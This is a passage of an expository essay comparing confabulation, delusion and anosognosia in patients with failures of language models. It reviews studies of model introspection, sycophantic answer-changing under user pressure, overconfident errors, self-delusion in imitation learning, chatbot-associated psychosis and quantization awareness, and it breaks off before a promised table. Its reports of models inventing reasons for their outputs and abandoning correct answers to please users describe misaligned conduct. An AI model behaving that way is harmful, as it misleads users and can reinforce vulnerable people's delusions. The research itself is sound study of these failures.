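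*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes an experiment much like the one with haggis. Lindsey asked Claude Opus 4.1 for the first word that came to mind when it read an unrelated sentence, but forced the answer to be "bread". The model later called the word an accident. But when he added the activity pattern for "bread" to the network before the answer, the model claimed the word as its own and invented a reason it had come to mind, though it soon backed away from that reason. Adding the pattern after the answer had no such effect.

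The model was partly right here. Its claim relied on a record of what it had been about to write, and the researcher had falsified that record. Only its explanation of why "bread" had come to mind had no basis.

### Do models know more about themselves than an outsider does?

Computer scientists now apply much the same standard as Nisbett and Wilson. A model has "privileged access" if it can report something about itself that an outsider with the same evidence couldn't. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour, and trained other models on the same records of that behaviour. The models predicted their own behaviour better than the other models predicted it.

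Later results conflict. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that models trained to explain their own internal workings explained them better than other models did, even more capable ones. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped predict its behaviour more than explanations by models from other families did. But in *Would this change your answer?* (2026), two small models were trained on data about themselves and each other, and each predicted the other as well as it predicted itself.

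*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) compared models' stated judgements about the grammar of sentences with the probabilities they gave those sentences. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of similar models. Some of the positive results may therefore have another explanation. A model resembles itself more than any other model, so it will describe itself fairly well by describing what a model like it would do.

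Lindsey's main experiment avoids this problem by planting something that an outsider could not infer from the model's past behaviour. He added the activity pattern for a word to the network and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the word in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. In one failed trial, it denied noticing anything but used the injected word, saying "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

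In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that the model may have detected only that something was unusual. They added a condition in which the prompt described the model as obsessed with some topic, but nothing was injected into the network. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had passed a version of Lindsey's test, often reported these prompts as injected thoughts. Even when "a manipulated prompt" was one of the possible answers, they couldn't reliably distinguish manipulated prompts from injected thoughts. This weakens the claim that models monitor their internal states, at least for the models in the study. But detecting that something was unusual would not have been enough for Claude to name the right word, "ocean".

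Such reports also depend heavily on the prompt. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that a Qwen model with 32 billion weights reported 0.3% of injections by default. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it reported 39.9%, and false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. A model that fails to report something may therefore still have access to it, like the participants who noticed swapped photographs but kept quiet.

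*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) sensibly counts a report as introspection only if the state it describes helped to cause the report. The paper dismisses one model's account of itself as mimicry of how people talk, but accepts another, in which a model worked out its own temperature setting. Even the second example is doubtful, because *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites a later finding that models judge their own temperature no better than they judge that of other models.

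### Repetition or an interpreter?

The simplest explanation of "carried the 1" is that the model repeated what people write when asked how they added two numbers. This requires no interpreter and no wish to appear coherent. It can't account for every case, since a model asked why it picked a random option in a game has no textbook answer to repeat. But a network trained on coherent text will tend to continue a conversation coherently, and one way to do so is to give a plausible reason for the choice just made.

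An experiment could distinguish between these possibilities. Researchers would alter the last-digit feature, as they did for *Polymer*, so that the model answers 98 to 36 + 59. They would then undo the change and ask the model how it got 98. In a separate conversation, they would show the model the same sum and wrong answer as a stranger's work and ask how the stranger got it.

| What produces the explanation | Own answer of 98 | Stranger's answer of 98 |
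|---|---|---|
| Repetition of textbook methods | Carrying, which gives 95 | Carrying, which gives 95 |
| General skill at coherent text | A story that leads to 98 | A similar story |
| An interpreter for one's own actions | A story that leads to 98 | More readiness to call it a mistake |
| Access to the real process | Something about the altered step | A guess |

Nobody seems to have published this experiment. It would need many different sums and a check that chatbot training hadn't taught the model to defend its own answers, because that habit would look the same as an interpreter.

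Plunkett and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices using randomly generated preferences, such as how much weight to give each feature of a product. The models could then state these weights fairly accurately without seeing their earlier choices. Because the weights were random, the models could not have copied them from human explanations, so their reports of their own behaviour do not always repeat what humans have written. But Singh and colleagues point out that training may also have stored a description of the preferences, and the models may have reported that description without observing how they made a choice.

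The wider sense of "confabulation" fits models better than the memory sense. It doesn't require a personal past, and researchers can compare a model's explanation with the process that produced the answer, which is much harder with a patient. Hirstein's definition is still hard to apply, because it is unclear whether a model believes its explanation, or in what sense it should have known better. Bortolotti's account of why people confabulate fits models even less well, since nothing in the addition example suggests that the model has a self-image to protect.

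Nisbett and Wilson's theory fits best, because a language model learns the surrounding culture's stock explanations from its training text. The theory also makes a testable prediction, that a model will explain itself no better than an outsider can, and this prediction has failed in some of the experiments. But the theory is about healthy people, so its success doesn't support a comparison with brain damage. It also doesn't apply to most fabricated answers, such as the birthday DeepSeek-V3 invented for Kalai, because in those the model isn't explaining anything it has done.

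## What does calling a model deluded assume?

Calling a model "deluded" is a stronger claim than saying it confabulates, because a deluded person keeps a false belief despite plain proof against it. By this standard DeepSeek-V3 was not deluded about Kalai's birthday, since it gave a different date each time. But models repeat some errors while appearing fully confident, and in 2025 a group of computer scientists began calling these "delusions". Whether the word fits depends partly on why patients become deluded, which has two leading explanations.

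### Why would someone believe in an impostor?

Researchers have applied both explanations to Capgras syndrome, the belief that a double has replaced someone close. Max Coltheart, Robyn Langdon and Ryan McKay argue that a delusion requires two faults. The first puts the strange idea into the patient's head. Most people sweat slightly more when they see a familiar face than a stranger's, and electrodes on the skin can measure the difference. In 1997 Hadyn Ellis and colleagues found no such difference in five Capgras patients. Such a patient recognises his wife's face but does not feel what he normally feels on seeing her, and her being an impostor would explain the missing feeling.

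This fault can't be the whole cause, because some people with damage to the lower, inner part of the frontal lobes also lack the skin response to familiar faces but don't believe in impostors. Coltheart and colleagues therefore infer a second fault, an impaired ability to reject an idea that conflicts with everything else the person knows. They connect it with damage to the right frontal lobe.

Some invented numbers show how large the second fault must be. Suppose a man starts out thinking there is a one-in-a-million chance that a double has replaced his wife. He would feel no warmth on seeing his real wife's face one time in a thousand, and would never feel any on seeing a double's. The missing warmth multiplies the odds of a double by 1,000, which raises them to only about one in a thousand. If he took into account both the starting odds and the missing warmth, he would conclude that something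 was wrong with him. McKay suggests that deluded patients give too much weight to how well an idea explains their experience and too little to how unlikely it was in the first place.

The other explanation, from Philip Corlett, Paul Fletcher and colleagues, starts from the theory that the brain constantly predicts what will happen next and learns from its mistakes. When a prediction doesn't match what happens, the brain produces a signal called a prediction error. If it sends this signal when nothing surprising has happened, ordinary things seem full of meaning, and the patient looks for an explanation. In Capgras syndrome, the mismatch arises because the man expects to feel warmth and doesn't. Each time this happens, he recalls the idea of the impostor, which strengthens it. On this view, the process that creates the delusion also maintains it, so a second fault may not be needed to explain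 it.

In 2007 Corlett, Fletcher and colleagues scanned people's brains while they learned which foods made an imaginary patient ill. In people with psychosis, part of the right frontal lobe distinguished less clearly between surprising and expected results, and this abnormality was related to the severity of their delusions. That supports the theory for psychosis in general, but it doesn't explain why one man comes to believe in a particular impostor. The two-factor theory better explains the content of a delusion, but its evidence for a second fault depends heavily on the patients who lack the skin response and have no delusion. Corlett has disputed whether comparing them with deluded patients supports the theory.

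### Is there a belief, and what prompted it?

Both theories assume that the patient has a belief, that something abnormal prompted it, and that evidence fails to remove it.

Most model errors have no obvious abnormal cause. Kalai's question about his birthday was ordinary, and the network processed it in the ordinary way. Pretraining does use a kind of prediction error, since it adjusts the weights according to how low a probability the model gave the next token. But an algorithm calculates this error exactly, whereas Corlett and Fletcher's theory is about false signals of surprise. The adjustments also stop when training ends, so a conversation doesn't strengthen a false answer in the weights the way recalling the impostor strengthens the patient's idea.

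Belief is a harder matter. One could say that a model believes whatever it has high confidence in, but there are several ways to measure confidence. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, followed four of them through the same conversations:

- the confidence that the model states in words
- the probability of the tokens in its answer
- the probability it gives to "true" when asked whether its answer is true or false
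- a reading of its internal activity, based on what had distinguished its right first answers from its wrong ones

In the small model Qwen2.5-7B, stated confidence fell as the user kept talking, even when accuracy did not, while the probability of the answer's tokens often rose. The internal reading rose both when the model switched to the right answer and when it kept a wrong one. This last result held up on new questions only for Qwen2.5-7B, with some support from one other model out of five.

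Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found a similar division between token probabilities, which indicated whether an answer was right, and stated confidence, which better predicted whether the model would then give or withhold it. Anyone who calls a model deluded therefore has to say which measure counts as its belief.

These results don't prove that models have no beliefs, because people's actions don't always match their words either. Some patients with Capgras syndrome never look for the missing spouse or call the police, and some philosophers therefore doubt that delusions are beliefs at all. But the 84-year-old man who broke down the bathroom door to get at the "impostor" evidently took the idea seriously.

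### What models do when a user objects

It is easier to test whether a model resists evidence than whether it has beliefs. Most experiments start with a user who simply objects, which is a weaker challenge than presenting evidence. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which ten models changed an average of 46% of their answers when asked "are you sure?" No psychiatrist would call a patient's conviction a delusion if it gave way that often.

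That figure mixes right answers that the models dropped with wrong ones that they corrected. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) separates the two. Under pressure from the user, a Qwen model dropped 41.8% of its right answers and a Llama model 43.1%, but they corrected only 12.5% and 14.0% of their wrong ones. According to *PARROT* (2025), a paper on a similar test, an earlier study called SycEval instead found more changes from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

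Part of the disagreement may come from how much the model can write before it commits to a new answer. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gave small models multiple-choice questions and then objected: "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The limit on reply length greatly affected how many errors the models corrected.

| Model | Longest reply, in tokens | Right answers dropped | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy, in points |
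|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 256 | 16.9% | 27.3% | +1.2 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 1,024 | 19.7% | 33.7% | +2.2 |

Whether an objection raises overall accuracy also depends on how many answers were right to begin with. With the longer limit, Qwen3-4B started with 66% of its answers right. It then corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers, which added 14.7 points, and dropped 13.6% of its right ones, which removed 9.0 points, for a net gain of 5.7 points. In general, if a model corrects a share c of its wrong answers and drops a share k of its right ones, the objection raises accuracy only when the starting accuracy is below c/(c + k), which is 76% for Qwen3-4B.

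With the longer limit, both Qwen models corrected more of their wrong answers than random switching would. Each question had four options, so replacing every wrong answer with a random alternative would correct a third of them. OLMo-2 did not clearly exceed that rate. It began 80% of its longer replies with a concession such as "You're right" but dropped only about a fifth of its right answers, so such a concession is poor evidence that a model has changed its answer.

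Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven leading models. They replayed the same conversation with and without the user's objection, to separate its effect from ordinary variation. In one test, the models judged whether the narrator of a short story had acted wrongly. When the user expressed the opposite opinion fairly confidently, GPT-5-mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than it did with no objection. When the user questioned the verdict without giving an opinion, the increase was only 5 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increase was 13 points after an opposing opinion and 22 after a question. Neither kind of objection had an effect on Claude Opus 5. Across the models, the effect of expressing an opposing opinion barely predicted the effect of questioning the verdict without giving one.

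Huang and Zhang did not treat the consensus verdicts on the moral stories as the truth, so they used arithmetic problems to tell right answers from wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed its calculations in 15% of replies when nobody objected, but in 70% to 91% under most of the politely worded objections. When it showed them, it usually finished with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 often changed its answer without any visible calculation. It abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones when faced with a confident opposing opinion.

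Pressure can also come from other models. According to *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), when other models all give the same wrong answer, they sway a model that was right more than they sway a model that was wrong when they all give the right one. However, *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) found that larger models and those trained to reason generally gave way less.

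The usual complaint in most of these experiments is that models give in too easily, which is nearly the opposite of a delusion. But an objection without a reason is hardly evidence, so a model may be right to ignore it, and giving in to it doesn't show that the model responds to evidence.

### Errors that outlast an objection

Tran tested ways to correct persistent errors, using 81 trivia questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered wrongly and still got wrong when the user asked again. Further requests to answer corrected two of them, and starting a new chat corrected none. Stating the right answer corrected between 75% and 95%, depending on the wording.

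A deluded patient would not behave like this, since he keeps his belief even though people have usually told him the truth many times. But accepting the right answer doesn't show that the model has good judgement, because it also abandoned many right answers when the user suggested a plausible wrong one. In Tran's experiments, the model tended to adopt whatever answer came last, whereas in the two-factor theory a failed check leaves the patient with one idea that he defends against everybody.

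The model also gave up most of its persistent errors when Tran allowed it to abstain. It abstained on 94% of the questions it kept getting wrong, but also on 62% of those it kept getting right, so this is only a rough sign that it could tell the two apart.

Differences between the tests may explain the apparent contradiction between Tran's results and Lee's, in which a bare objection corrected up to half of the errors. Lee's models could reason at length before choosing from four options that included the right answer. Tran's models had to recall a name or date in a brief reply, and the test used only 81 questions on which errors had already persisted after a second request.

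*Delusions of Large Language Models* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term "LLM delusion" for errors in which a model has unusually high confidence. An error counts as a delusion if the model's confidence in it is higher than its average confidence in its right answers on the same test. How common delusions are depends on how one measures confidence. When Qwen2.5-7B answered trivia questions, delusions made up 21% of its errors if confidence was measured by token probabilities, 32% if measured by how often the model repeated the answer, and 78% if measured by the confidence it stated. The last figure mainly shows that this model states high confidence whether or not it is right.

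Xu and colleagues found that these errors were harder to remove than others. When told to admit ignorance, models were less likely to decline these questions, even after training on examples of "I don't know". When asked to reconsider, they stuck to these answers more often. The researchers see a resemblance to psychiatric delusions, but much of it follows from the definition, because a model that gives an answer a very high probability will probably give it again.

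They also ran a test closer to the clinical criterion, in which they gave three models 20 relevant passages for each question. The passages often contained real evidence against the false answer.

| Model | Reduction in "delusions" | Reduction in other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68% | 69% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 55% |

The "delusions" gave way to evidence about as readily as the other errors, and more readily in Mistral. Resistance to evidence distinguishes a delusion from an ordinary false belief, and most of these errors did not show it on this test.

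These confident errors also had ordinary causes. Xu and colleagues trained models on questions about imaginary things and deliberately added false answers. The models became confident in an error more often when the false answers to a question all agreed than when they varied. Some confident errors appeared even without added false answers, because the training set contained many similar questions that shared a different answer. Removing those questions reduced confident errors from 0.7% of all answers to 0.1%. The psychiatric definition also requires that nearly everyone else disagree with the belief, but many people may believe a mistake that is common in the training text.

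If Vannacci's distinction between ordinary and delusional confabulation rests on resistance to correction, the obvious criterion, then the label depends on how the user tries to correct the error. Tran's 81 errors would be delusional if the user only asked again, but mostly ordinary if the user supplied the answer. The same problem affects the confabulations that Kim and colleagues define as surviving every rewording, because a document might still correct them. A doctor who uses a chatbot would learn more from being told that asking twice is a poor check, and that a passage containing the answer is a much better one, than from the label. In Tran's tests, a single retrieved sentence corrected 67% to 76% of persistent errors when it contained the answer, and at most 12% when it did not.

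### A delusion with a defined cause

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses "self-delusion" to mean that a model treats its own actions as evidence about the world. This use of the word doesn't rely on any likeness to patients. The paper's example is an imaginary chatbot at a fast-food restaurant that says cheeseburgers are on the menu, agrees when the customer corrects this to tacos, and goes back to cheeseburgers when asked again.

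The problem arises when a model learns from an expert who knows something that the model cannot see. Suppose someone tosses a coin and hides it from the model but shows it to the expert, who names the correct side 90% of the time. (In Ortega and colleagues' own example the expert is always right, but they note that the problem also occurs with an imperfect one.) Before the expert speaks, the model should give heads a probability of 50%. If the expert picks heads, the probability becomes

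P(heads | expert picks heads) = (0.9 × 0.5) ÷ (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

So far the model is right to change its estimate. Suppose it now takes the expert's place. It hasn't seen the coin, so it picks a side at random, say heads, and "heads" goes into its record where the expert's choices used to go. If the model treats it as the expert's choice, the same calculation raises its estimate from 50% to 90%, although it has no new evidence about the coin.

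A second choice on the same toss makes the problem worse. The model is imitating an expert who probably saw heads, so it will pick heads again 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If it does, its estimate that the toss was heads rises to almost 99% (0.81 ÷ 0.82).

The remedy is to treat the model's own choice as an intervention, a term from the theory of causation. The expert's choice is informative because the coin influenced it. Nothing about the coin influenced the model's choice, so the calculation should leave that choice out. In the usual notation, where "do" marks an intervention,

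P(heads | do(pick heads)) = P(heads) = 0.5

The model can still learn from the consequences of its choice, for instance if somebody then uncovers the coin.

Ortega and colleagues show the effect in a game with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best and chooses it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. The model imitates the expert for 20 rounds without knowing the best machine. In two of the three runs where it took its own choices as evidence, it settled on a wrong machine. In all three runs where it treated its choices as interventions, it tried more machines and ended up choosing mainly the best one.

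Losing money should have corrected the model, but its own choices outweighed the losses. Each time the model chooses a machine, it multiplies the odds that this machine is the best, compared with any other, by 6 (0.6 ÷ 0.1). A failure to pay out divides those odds by 3 (0.75 ÷ 0.25), so the model doubles the odds in favour of a machine that has just lost. This comes closer to a clinical delusion than the confident errors that Xu and colleagues studied, because the model becomes more confident in a false idea despite evidence against it. But nothing in the model is broken. It predicts the expert correctly and goes wrong only because it treats its own choices as if they were the expert's.

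Language models can make the same mistake because each token they produce becomes part of their context, and the people who wrote their training text often knew things they didn't write down. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that can't identify the author of a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". In the training text, people who named an author usually knew who it was, so the model continues as if Maxwell were the author. This could explain why a model elaborates on a fabricated answer, but not why it guessed in the first place.

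Training can teach a model to make the right distinction. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model make its own choices while an expert indicates what he would have done at each step. This requires an expert who can see the hidden facts. Douglas and colleagues showed that further training on the results of the model's own actions can work without one. In their study, a small model learned to open a padlock with 15 switches by watching experts who knew the code. The correct settings of ten switches were always the same, and those of the other five changed from game to game. After watching the experts, the model expected its own guesses about those five to be right. Training on its own games reduced a measure of this mistake from 1.39 to 0.18, where 0 means none. The model opened the padlock about as often as before (17% of the time, up from 16%), so the main change was in what it expected.

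Training a language model to be a chatbot also uses the model's own replies, and Douglas and colleagues suggest that this training reduces self-delusion in the same way, though they did not test this on a full-sized language model. Other experiments suggest that a model's own answers still influence it more than they should. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B about the latitudes of cities, then gave it advice, or none, and asked again. The model changed 32.5% of its answers when the researchers hid its first answer but only 13.1% when they left it visible, even though that answer added no information about the city. The model also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted its first answer, so a general resistance to changing answers does not explain the results.

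*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models assign up to 26% more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user. This would fit Ortega and colleagues' account if models had learned from training text that the assistant's side of a conversation is usually right. But chatbot training could also have caused the effect, and neither experiment isolates the cause.

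Ortega and colleagues' term has a clear advantage over the borrowed ones because it names a mechanism that one can calculate, look for and try to remove. A different name for the mechanism would work just as well. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) discusses the mechanism together with the related problem of "causal confusion". In the standard example, a system learns to drive from recordings in which a dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The system may learn to brake because the light is on, although the driver was braking for a hazard on the road.

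### "AI psychosis"

The popular term "AI psychosis" describes people who lose touch with reality during long conversations with a chatbot. Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist interviewed in UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* (2026), prefers "AI-associated psychosis" because the shorter term implies that the chatbot caused the illness. Heavy chatbot use might instead be an early symptom. One of his patients showers a lot at the start of a manic episode, and nobody thinks the showers cause the mania. A chatbot might also worsen an episode that would have happened anyway, or bring it on sooner.

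The best figures so far come from the medical records of Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, reported in Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). Of 215,712 people who received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026, researchers classified 28 as having psychosis linked to their use of a chatbot. For 61% of the 28, it was a first episode. The chatbot had made existing symptoms worse in 64% of the cases, and the delusion was about the chatbot in 21%. The chatbot rarely set off new symptoms.

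Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for sycophancy, in May 2024. The model's sycophancy may have contributed, but chatbots were also becoming much more popular at the time. The study covers a single medical centre, and its rating system has not been clinically validated. Doctors may not have asked every patient about chatbots, so the 0.013% figure includes only recorded cases and the true rate could be higher.

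The researchers found another 28 patients who had delusions about AI but no record of using it. "AI delusion" could mean any of four things: a delusion about AI like theirs, a belief that a chatbot has encouraged, one of Xu and colleagues' confident errors, or Ortega and colleagues' self-delusion. *PARROT* describes Syco-bench, a sycophancy test that uses another term, "delusion acceptance", for whether a model goes along with a user's delusion.

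A chatbot can make a user's delusion worse simply by agreeing with it, without fabricating anything. This tendency to agree is what worries psychiatrists. A model that was deluded in the clinical sense would have the opposite fault, because it would hold too firmly to its own view. Using the word "deluded" for both the model and the user can therefore mislead, since it suggests that the model passes its own delusions on to the user.

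## Do models have anything like anosognosia?

Two papers from 2026 compare failures of language models with anosognosia, a patient's unawareness of a deficit. One uses clinical research on the condition to design experiments on models, and the other argues that "anosodiaphoria", knowing of a deficit but not caring, is a better word for the failure that paper describes.

### Unaware of a paralysed side

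Neurologists knew before Babinski that patients can be unaware of what brain damage has done to them. *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia an Extended Editorial* (Gainotti, 2026) cites Gabriel Anton's work in the 1890s on patients who did not know that they could not see. Babinski described the same unawareness in paralysed patients and noted that it occurred without general confusion. According to *Unawareness of deficits in neuropsychological syndromes* (McGlynn and Schacter, 1989), his two patients remained unaware for several months, although at first their minds otherwise worked well. Such a patient may lift only the healthy arm when a doctor asks him to lift both, and claim that he has lifted both. A woman whose case dates from 1924 remembered falling and being unable to get up, and said, "It is curious, it is as if I had been paralysed."

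Estimates of how many stroke patients have anosognosia range from 1% to 77%, as Besharati, Crucianelli and Fotopoulou report in *Restoring awareness* (2014). Much of the variation comes from the definition. The figure is 10% to 18% when it includes only patients who admit their paralysis after a doctor demonstrates it, or not at all. Estimates also depend on when patients are assessed. In a study of 58 patients with damage to the right hemisphere, 38% were unaware of their paralysis after three days, 18% after a week and 5% after six months. Some of this recovery may not be real, because patients who hear the same question repeatedly can learn which answer the doctors expect.

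Unawareness can be selective. McGlynn and Schacter describe a 76-year-old woman who knew that her memory was poor and her left arm was paralysed, but denied that her left leg was paralysed. Unawareness can also be partial. *Assessment of Anosognosia for Motor Impairments* describes an 89-year-old woman who, six months after her stroke, admitted that her left arm was weak when she could not move it at all. Other patients say they are paralysed and then try to get up and walk.

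Some patients who deny their paralysis show in other ways that they know about it, which researchers call implicit awareness. Two small studies, using different tests, found it in six of seven patients and in five of twelve.

### Why don't they notice?

One explanation of anosognosia is that people have to discover a paralysis by trying to move the arm and noticing that nothing happens. A stroke often removes feeling from the arm too, and many patients have neglect, which means they ignore one side of space. They therefore get little evidence of the paralysis, and if their memory or reasoning is also poor, they may not draw the right conclusion from it.

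Lost feeling and neglect account for some cases, but researchers have found patients who are unaware of their paralysis without having these problems, and patients who have them but know that they are paralysed. Gainotti adds that patients with neglect still deny their weakness when a doctor holds the paralysed arm on the side they attend to. Lost feeling and neglect probably make unawareness more likely or more severe, but they are not necessary for it.

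Jenkinson and Fotopoulou's *Motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia* reviews a newer theory of how people know that they have moved. When someone decides to lift an arm, the brain predicts what the movement will feel and look like, then compares the prediction with sensory feedback. If the comparison fails, the patient may experience the movement she intended even though her arm did not move.

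Besharati and colleagues describe two experiments that support this. In the first, patients watched a realistic artificial hand that did not move. They reported seeing it move more often when they had intended to move their own hand than when they expected someone else to do it. In the second, three patients wore blindfolds and tried to draw lines with the healthy hand and circles with the paralysed one. Their lines became oval, so they must have been trying to draw the circles. These results explain well why a patient thinks she has just lifted her arm, but not why she still thinks so after her doctors and family have told her otherwise, or why some patients say the arm belongs to somebody else.

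The two-factor theory, which Coltheart and colleagues developed for delusions such as Capgras syndrome, is meant to fill this gap. In 2005 Coltheart and two co-authors applied it to anosognosia. The first factor is whatever keeps the patient from noticing the paralysis directly, such as lost feeling or a false experience of movement. The second is an impaired ability to give up the old belief that the arm works. *The ABCs of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, a summary for doctors, similarly places the main problem in forming or checking beliefs when patients have lost little feeling and have no neglect.

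A general difficulty in revising beliefs should make patients unaware of all their deficits, but the 76-year-old woman accepted that her arm was paralysed. A defender of the theory could reply that the first factor affected only her leg. That may be true, but nobody can check it now.

Emotion may also play a part. Gainotti notes that some of Babinski's patients had dreaded paralysis for years before they seemed to ignore it, which made him suspect that the denial protected them. In a more recent experiment, negative comments on patients' performance improved their awareness, while positive comments had no effect. So emotion seems to matter, but if denial protects people from distress, criticism might have been expected to increase the denial. Most researchers now think that several faults combine, and that the combination differs from patient to patient.

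### Seeing oneself on video

In 2009 Fotopoulou and colleagues reported on LM, a woman of 76 who could not move her left side after a stroke. She claimed she could walk and clap her hands, and remembered walking around the ward. Seeing her paralysed arm had not changed her mind. The researchers then showed her a 90-second video of herself answering questions about her paralysis. She said at once that she had not been very realistic and that the video had changed her mind. A month later she was still aware of the paralysis, and she now scored above average on a questionnaire for depression.

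There are two main explanations. The first is that the video showed LM herself from the outside, as she would see another person, and some patients are more willing to admit a deficit when the question is about someone else in their position. The second is that she wasn't trying to move while she watched, so no intended movement could interfere with what she saw.

The result is striking but has rarely been repeated. Kim, Park and Kim (2025), in *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke*, found three studies of video self-observation, with four patients between them. Two of the four took part in a 2015 study, one 15 days after the stroke and the other 89 days after. Both improved at once, though Moro (2015), in *Another perspective on anosognosia*, reports that the benefit did not automatically extend to every activity. Allum, Whittaker and Green, in *Knowing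 and not knowing*, describe the fourth patient, DT, a man in his fifties. The video had the same dramatic effect on him, but his anosognosia came back. According to Gainotti, DT found the discovery so distressing that he tried to avoid further sessions.

Patients also may not need to see themselves to gain insight into their illness. In a study of 40 people with schizophrenia, some watched a video of their own psychotic symptoms and others watched an actor portraying the same symptoms. Both groups understood their illness better afterwards, with no clear difference between them.

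### Models with rounded weights

In *Anosognosia in LLMs*, Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) tested whether language models can tell that something has impaired them. They impaired the models by quantization, which rounds each weight so that it can be stored in fewer bits. A 16-bit weight can take 65,536 values, an 8-bit weight 256, and a 4-bit weight only 16. People use quantization because a 4-bit model needs only about a quarter of the memory of a 16-bit one, even though it may make more mistakes.

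The researchers took four openly available models with 8 to 32 billion weights and quantized each to 8-bit and 4-bit weights. They used three methods. The simplest rounds each weight to the nearest available value, and the other two, GPTQ and AWQ, use sample text to choose a rounding that degrades the model less. The researchers then asked each version whether its internals had been modified, whether its weights were quantized, and whether the weights had 16, 8 or 4 bits. Each question came in 240 wordings, and the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning first.

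The models could not reliably answer whether they were quantized. The 8-bit versions gave much the same answers as the originals. Some 4-bit versions, such as Qwen3-8B's, answered more often that they were, but others did not, and the answers varied widely with the rounding method. Izawa and colleagues think the changes reflect general damage to the models rather than awareness of that damage.

They next tried an equivalent of LM's video. They showed each model one of its own answers to an ordinary question before asking about its condition. This didn't help consistently either.

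They trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity to find out whether it contained the information at all. The classifier uses a weighted sum of the activity's components to label a model as 16-bit, 8-bit or 4-bit. Before the network's first quantized layer, it was right a third of the time, no better than guessing. Immediately after that layer, it was right nearly 100% of the time. The models' written answers contained almost no trace of this information. When the researchers fed those answers to the original 16-bit model and trained a classifier on its internal activity, accuracy stayed below 40%.

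This explains why the "video" failed. Anyone watching LM's video could see that her arm did not move, but nobody could tell from the models' answers that the weights had been rounded.

Izawa and colleagues tried to train the missing ability. Training on text helped only when a model could compare several answers. After 42,000 examples, the models judged a single answer correctly 35% to 39% of the time, where guessing gives 33%. Given three answers, one each from the 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit versions, they picked out the version they were asked for 61% to 63% of the time. They recognised the 4-bit answer in more than 85% of cases but could not tell 8 bits from 16. Getting 85% of the 4-bit cases and half of the others right would give about 62% overall, which is close to their actual score.

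Training on internal activity seemed to work much better. The researchers added the same small set of extra weights to the 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions and trained those weights to report each version's number of bits. Since all three versions received identical prompts, only their internal activity could reveal the answer. Accuracy passed 90% within 600 training steps and reached 100%, even for wordings not in the training set. When the researchers repeated the training on three identical copies of the 16-bit model with three different labels, accuracy stayed at 33%, so the models in the main experiment were using internal differences.

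But this skill, which the researchers had trained using GPTQ, did not carry over to other kinds of quantization. The 8-bit models made by the other two methods always answered "16-bit". Accuracy fell sharply even with GPTQ when the number of weights rounded as a group changed. Training on two methods instead of one did not solve the problem. When the researchers asked the trained models whether they were abnormal or quantized, the unquantized ones also said yes more often than before. The models had learned to attach labels to particular patterns, much as a patient may learn what to say to the doctor without understanding that he is paralysed.

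### Does the label fit?

Anosognosia is the loss of an awareness that other people have. Healthy people know that they can move their arms, and most people who become paralysed soon know that they can't, but a paralysed patient with anosognosia does not. In Izawa and colleagues' experiment, neither the quantized models nor the undamaged 16-bit models could reliably report their condition, so there is no reason to think that quantization took any awareness away. Izawa and colleagues concede that models probably never developed the monitoring that patients have lost.

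The questions also differ from those doctors ask. A doctor asks whether the patient can lift her arm, but asking a model how many bits its weights have is more like asking the patient whether an artery in her brain is blocked. Nobody can feel the state of their own brain tissue, and no neurologist would call that inability anosognosia.

The models also did not clearly hold a false belief about themselves. The prompts about modification and quantization described both possibilities as equally likely, and the model had to choose one. If it had no information, it could only guess, which is very different from a patient with anosognosia insisting that they have just walked to the bathroom.

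Many of the "patients" weren't ill. The table shows, in percentage points, how quantization changed scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning.

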